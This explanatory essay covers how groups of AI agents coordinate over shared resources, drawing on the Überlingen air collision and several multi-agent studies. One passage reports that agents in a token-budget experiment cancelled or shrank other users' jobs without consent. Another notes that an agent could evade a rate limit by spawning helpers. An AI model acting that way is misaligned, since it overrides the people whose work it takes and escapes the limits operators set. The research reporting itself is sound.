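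The limit has to be at the queue. In Anthropic's experiment the flood came from programs that the agents had written, so a limit on the model's tool calls would have missed it. The limit should also apply to each user's agents as a group, or an agent could get around it by starting ten helpers. The queue could also serve users in turn, so that asking more often gains nothing. It would then work like Jacobson's gateway, which doesn't depend on senders to limit themselves.

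The tool can also find the right load by Chiu and Jain's method. For example, it could raise the number of jobs a fleet may run at once by one after each minute without a rejection, and halve that number after a rejection. This should work better in the tool than in the slower agents, since Chiu and Jain expected feedback to become less useful as its delay grew.

The random delay has to suit the length of the work. Spreading requests over one second is enough for a server that answers in milliseconds, but not for agents that each occupy a test machine for five minutes. For scheduled jobs, Amazon gives each machine its own constant delay instead of a new random one each time, so that any overload recurs in a pattern engineers can recognise. An operator could likewise give each agent a constant delay derived from its identification number.

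Asking the model to choose at random is less dependable. In DPBench, no deadlocks occurred in 20 runs when agents were told to sometimes wait, but the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that language models struggle to carry out random strategies reliably without outside help. A tool can help by drawing the random number for them. Suppose 30 agents choose among ten equally good servers. If 18 of them pick the first on the list, as 18 of Anthropic's agents picked one branch name, that server gets six times its fair share. If the tool assigns servers at random, each gets about three agents, and if it assigns them in rotation, each gets exactly three.

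Using different models or giving agents different backgrounds might also vary their choices. Anthropic expects this in real deployments, though it still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. It hasn't measured the effect, and DPBench tested only groups of one model. Some evidence suggests that copies can diverge as they work. When 45 Claude agents with identical prompts and a shared forum searched for security flaws, they came to specialise in different types. But the agents who built ray tracers and compilers could also communicate, so a forum doesn't guarantee variety. Assigning agents different roles or delays is more certain, much as Germany gave its solar panels different shutdown frequencies.

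Backing off can't reconcile contradictory tasks or create capacity. If users keep starting new agents that together submit 100 jobs an hour, and the queue can run 60, the backlog grows by 40 an hour no matter how long each agent waits between attempts, and somebody has to decide which jobs not to run.

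## Coordinators, team leads and messages between agents

When two aircraft are on a collision course, one should climb and the other descend within a minute. Airliners carry a device called TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), and the units in the two aircraft exchange very short messages to coordinate which one climbs and which descends.

### Two devices and a controller

At cruising altitude, TCAS warns the crew roughly 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and tells them to climb or descend roughly 35 seconds before. The first unit to detect the danger picks a direction and sends the other unit a message ruling out that direction, so if one aircraft is to climb, the other can only descend. The units repeat these messages every second. Occasionally both units pick the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher identification number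 then reverses its choice.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo aircraft and a Tupolev carrying 60 passengers approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident authority, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
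|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller begins telling the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: descend. The crew obeys within seconds | TCAS: climb. The crew has just begun to descend |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent | |
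| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The devices had coordinated correctly, and the controller's plan would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Boeing's crew followed their device and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. When the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the device's instruction to climb, the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

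The BFU found that the controller had noticed the danger too late, and that the air traffic company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested. The BFU also described the rules for TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal soon after the accident, reported that Russian procedures gave priority to the controller's instructions, while European airlines told pilots to follow TCAS. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently because the rules were ambiguous.

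Pilots must now follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller. They must also tell the controller, who must then not give them contrary instructions. A rule that put the controller first would not have prevented this collision, even if both crews had known it. The controller gave the Boeing's crew no instruction to change altitude in that last minute, so they would still have followed TCAS and descended. The rule had to favor TCAS because it was instructing both aircraft. Later TCAS software also detects when two aircraft are descending together because one crew isn't complying, and can reverse the other crew's instruction.

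### One agent for everyone or one for each user

AI agents can explain their plans to each other at length. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues tested how much this helps when each agent works for a different user. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request and decided for all of them, with teams that had one agent per user. The agents could message each other in some teams but not in others ("silent" teams). The tests covered 77 scenarios in four environments, and most scenarios ran 20 times in each arrangement.

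In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers need 288 million tokens and have 100 million. Nadia has 40 jobs that provide evidence for an executive review. Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, and the first few matter most. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday.

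All the jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, with every job about a third done. Running only Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's would use 99 million tokens, and all of those jobs would finish. But that requires someone to stop Omar's and Rosa's jobs early in the evening.

The study scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible plan:

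| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Messages clearly helped, since the teams without them finished almost nothing. But the teams with messages achieved less than half as much as the coordinator, which was well short of the optimum.

Larger teams did worse, partly because most of their agents never tried to change a job. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that tried fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5, and rose only from about 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6-sol. The lower scores of larger teams were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on unfinished jobs.

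The scheduling tool lets any agent cancel any job, and some agents dealt with the shortage by killing or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's.

Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, which isn't surprising, because the night is wasted unless somebody cuts something. However, the score doesn't record that a user lost a job without being asked, so an operator who chose models by score alone would favour those that take over in this way.

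### A lead that knows what to rank

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also instructed the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen didn't.

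Comparing the lead with the coordinator is not quite fair, because their instructions differed. Even the basic lead was told to put the budget where it did the most good per token, avoid equal shares and decide within fifteen minutes. The coordinator's instructions ended with a request to do its best for everyone. With the lead's instructions, the coordinator might have done just as well. The comparison with leaderless teams is more useful, because it suggests that agents were waiting for someone to set priorities. Further instructions about releasing unspent tokens and deferring to the lead changed the scores by less than one point.

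In the second environment, four users each want a code change merged before a release, but the shared test machines can't check every change in time. In one scenario, the changes need 130 minutes of testing and the machine is available for only 105, so the best plan drops the least important change. The teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 92% and 93%.

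The coordinators put the more valuable change first in at least 97% of pairs of merged changes. The teams did so in only 19% to 49% of pairs, while a random order would average 50%. When all the agents were told the release manager's priority order and a lead began by dropping the last change, both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 reached 97% of the best value, though with only five runs per scenario. Without a lead, Opus 5 did about as well when its agents were told the priority order, and Sonnet 5 did about as well when its agents were also told to drop the last change. The stated order therefore seems to have mattered more than the lead.

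### A full clinic

In the clinic environment, urgent patients call during a morning when every appointment is taken. An agent has to move a routine patient, book the urgent one before a deadline, then rebook the routine patient and notify them. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has 17 to 52 agents. In half of the scenarios, the facts that show the urgency arrive in one call, and in the rest they are spread over two to five calls. The table gives the share of cases in which both patients got a suitable appointment.

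| Model | Coordinator, one call | Team, one call | Coordinator, scattered | Team, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts usually widened the gap, but removing messages didn't. Teams without messages matched or beat teams with them for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, the team without messages succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the team with messages. Agents without messages could still read the calendar and the shared patient notes, so they had the information they needed in one place. The token-budget environment had no shared notes.

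In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 failed, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run, so missing information was not the main problem. Opus 5's agents often booked the patient on a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents tended to offer a waiting list, advice on self-care or the emergency department.

The most effective remedy was a firmer procedure, which required the teams to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering an alternative, act on facts from other callers such as relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not have these instructions, reached 84.3% and 74.2%. The teams improved this much without a lead, which suggests that many of their failures came from not knowing how much disruption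 the clinic would accept.

### Messages that arrive after the order

In the last environment, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip for 4, 8 or 16 people. In each scenario, one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as teams with messages did, and teams without messages rarely honoured it.

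In 94% to 99% of the teams' completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request had reached that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of cases, because the software delivered messages between the agent's turns. When the request was in the agent's context, the order followed it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't. Agents also overrode the request with their own edits in about two thirds to three quarters of runs.

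A check in the ordering tool fixed much of this. It refuses checkout until the agent has read all its waiting messages, much as a version check refuses a write based on an old copy. Paliskara and colleagues tested it by rerunning team runs that had failed:

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
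| Messages must be read before checkout | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and owners' acknowledgements | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Having a lead made no difference here, though it had helped greatly with the token budget. Like any other agent, the lead could still order before reading a message. The check can't make an agent act on what it has read, which may explain the remaining failures.

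### Pairs of programmers

The users in *Worse Together* want different things, but agents also struggle when their tasks are compatible. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks drawn from real open-source projects. Each agent had to add one feature in its own copy of the code and could message its partner at any time. The two features could always coexist, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions changed the same code. A pair succeeded if its changes merged and passed the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent built both features alone.

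The paper, which covers five models, gives two figures for the loss, probably because they cover different models. Its abstract reports that pairs succeeded 30% less often on average. Its introduction reports that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in 25% of tasks, about 50% less often than one agent. Two weaker Qwen models had smaller gaps because they did poorly even alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) uses the larger figure when it says the best agents lose "nearly half their capability" in pairs.

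Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, didn't answer questions, broke promises and misjudged what their partner was doing. In an exchange quoted by Stanford HAI, one agent warned that adding a certain section to both copies would cause a conflict, and the other replied that it would add the complete section, including its partner's part.

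Zhu expects the solution to come from training agents to collaborate, not from better prompts. The clinic results are a reason to doubt this, since three instructions were enough to put teams of newer models ahead of a coordinator. But someone can write down a clinic's correct procedure in advance. Two programmers changing the same function have to work out a design, and a general instruction to cooperate doesn't give them one. Stanford HAI also reports proposals to check whether agents have kept their commitments and to test more often whether their code fits together. An operator could try either without retraining a model.

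Discussion can also fail to bring out what only one agent knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents had favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of runs, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%.

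### A chief, a safety lead and a document

Having a leader doesn't always help. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, with a shared forum and code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another described the teams they should form, and a third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

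The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposed code changes and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because their agents avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a kind of team lead that did help. They compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

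No program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and meet the cost target. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

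With Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most 5 with two other models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would do on another.

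The manager had split the work into eight parts, and each programmer mostly stayed within one. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Averaged over the models, a single agent caught 24 points more sepsis cases than a team. In a statistical comparison of runs with the same record of testing, discovering and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. This explanation fits the recommender less well. Another Claude model read and labelled the transcripts for both tasks.

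The team tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. On the sepsis task, the following changes raised the share of cases caught by the average team:

| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 |
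| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 |
| Document and safety lead | 32 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program's safety and could edit any file to fix safety problems, no matter who wrote it. The token budget lead also had a definite result to protect, a ranking by value. The chief executive of Anthropic's swarm could also give orders, but had no result as definite to protect. This may explain why the two leads helped and the chief executive didn't, though nobody has compared these kinds of leader on the same task. Cursor's planners and workers fit the same pattern, since each planner is responsible for part of a project.

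A lead that delegates also costs money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with lead-run teams on building 50 web applications and found that the teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. Quality clearly improved in only one of four comparisons, in which GPT 6 Sol at medium reasoning effort passed 77.6% of tests alone and 84.9% as a team. The same model working alone at maximum effort passed 89%, at $4.82 per application compared with $3.07 for the medium-effort team.

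### Sharing discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found that agents benefited greatly from exchanging messages, even without a leader. Several copies of a model worked on the same problem and exchanged results through a shared log. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar puzzle games, three communicating Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved games as often as 13 independent agents, and five matched 33, counting a game as solved if any one agent succeeded.

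Success rates were low, at 4.6% for three agents and 8.0% for five, and all the successes of the five-agent teams came from four games. But on one of those games, five agents succeeded in 65% of runs, while a single agent failed in all 64 attempts. Giving a single agent five times the usual number of moves didn't close the gap, so extra moves alone don't explain the benefit.

The same method set records on two research problems. Agents packing irregular pieces into a rectangle scored 0.945, against a previous best of 0.894. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its own version was too slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message alone and made it fast, and a third improved the scoring rule. On the other problem, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits, and reached 1,957 bytes.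 The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a problem has three stages, and two agents would need these times in hours:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A alone | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Agent B alone | 7 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Sharing each solution at once | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

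Without sharing, the pair finishes when the faster agent has completed all three stages, after 13 hours. With sharing, both agents move on as soon as either completes a stage. In general, independent agents take as long as the agent with the shortest total time, while communicating agents take the sum of the fastest times for each stage. If a problem has only one stage, communicating saves no time.

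The model also shows that agents have to know when a stage is complete and keep trying different approaches. If five agents follow only two ideas between them, they search no faster than two agents would. Park and colleagues therefore required each agent to start with a different approach and to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better measured result. An agent that switched still had to keep some variation of its own.

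### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things, and both findings can be true. Park and colleagues mostly compared communicating agents with independent ones. Paliskara and colleagues and Khatua and colleagues mostly compared communicating agents with one agent that had the whole job. On the token budget, messages raised a team's score from 7% to 30% with Opus 5, and a coordinator still did twice as well.

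The tasks also differ in how agents can track their progress. The puzzle games report each completed level, and the packing and compression problems give a score whenever an agent asks for one, so an agent can check another's claim in minutes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the official test runs only at the end, two communicating agents solved 60.7% of tasks and the better of two independent agents solved 62.4%. That comparison was small, but it fits the one-stage case. In CooperBench, an agent can't check until the code merges whether its partner kept a promise to leave a function alone.

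Agents can also share a discovery without using it up. If one agent finds a better packing rule, the others can use it too, and the group succeeds if any member does, so each added agent gives it another chance. Tokens, appointments and test machines are different, because whatever one user gets is no longer available to the rest. A CooperBench pair also differs from the puzzle-solving group, because it fails if either feature fails, and a second agent therefore adds another way to fail.

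Finally, sharing takes effort that helps only later. In the compression task, the four agents were behind for about the first hour. On two of the games, Park and colleagues cut each agent's moves to a fifth, so that five agents together had as many moves as one. The team then did worse than a single agent.

An operator could therefore encourage agents to message each other when they are searching for one answer that a test can confirm and have enough time to use each other's results. When agents are dividing a scarce resource, a coordinator or a stated priority is likely to help more.

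### What a coordinator can't do

A coordinator has to fit everyone's requests into one context. If each user's request, files and later messages take up 20,000 tokens, a context of a million tokens has room for 50 users. In the clinic, coordinators handled up to 52 callers, but with Sonnet 5 they got only 60% of the scattered cases right. A coordinator also makes decisions one at a time. If each takes 30 seconds, it can make 120 an hour, however many users it has. A team lead needs less context because each user's agent keeps the details, but the lead depends on what those agents report.

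Users also have to accept the coordinator's decisions. In the token-budget experiment, every user's agent had a simple instruction that the lead had the final call. Outside an experiment, Omar might tell an agent to keep the routine checks running whatever the lead says. Letting only the lead change jobs would prevent this, but somebody needs the authority to set up the tool that way. The coordinator also has to know what matters most. The study's users described their deadlines honestly, and Rosa volunteered to wait. If the coordinator favors the job described as most urgent every night, users will soon learn to call everything urgent, and the ranking will become meaningless. Having a manager set the order, as in the merge queue, avoids this but takes some time.

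Agents from different companies have no common manager, and a company may not want to reveal its budget or plans to a rival's agent. TCAS works between rival airlines because each unit reveals only a direction, a fixed rule breaks ties, and every crew is supposed to know which instruction takes priority. A booking system could use the same method to decide which of two agents gives way when both want one appointment, but not to decide which patient needs it more, because a message with two possible values can't carry the facts needed to judge that.
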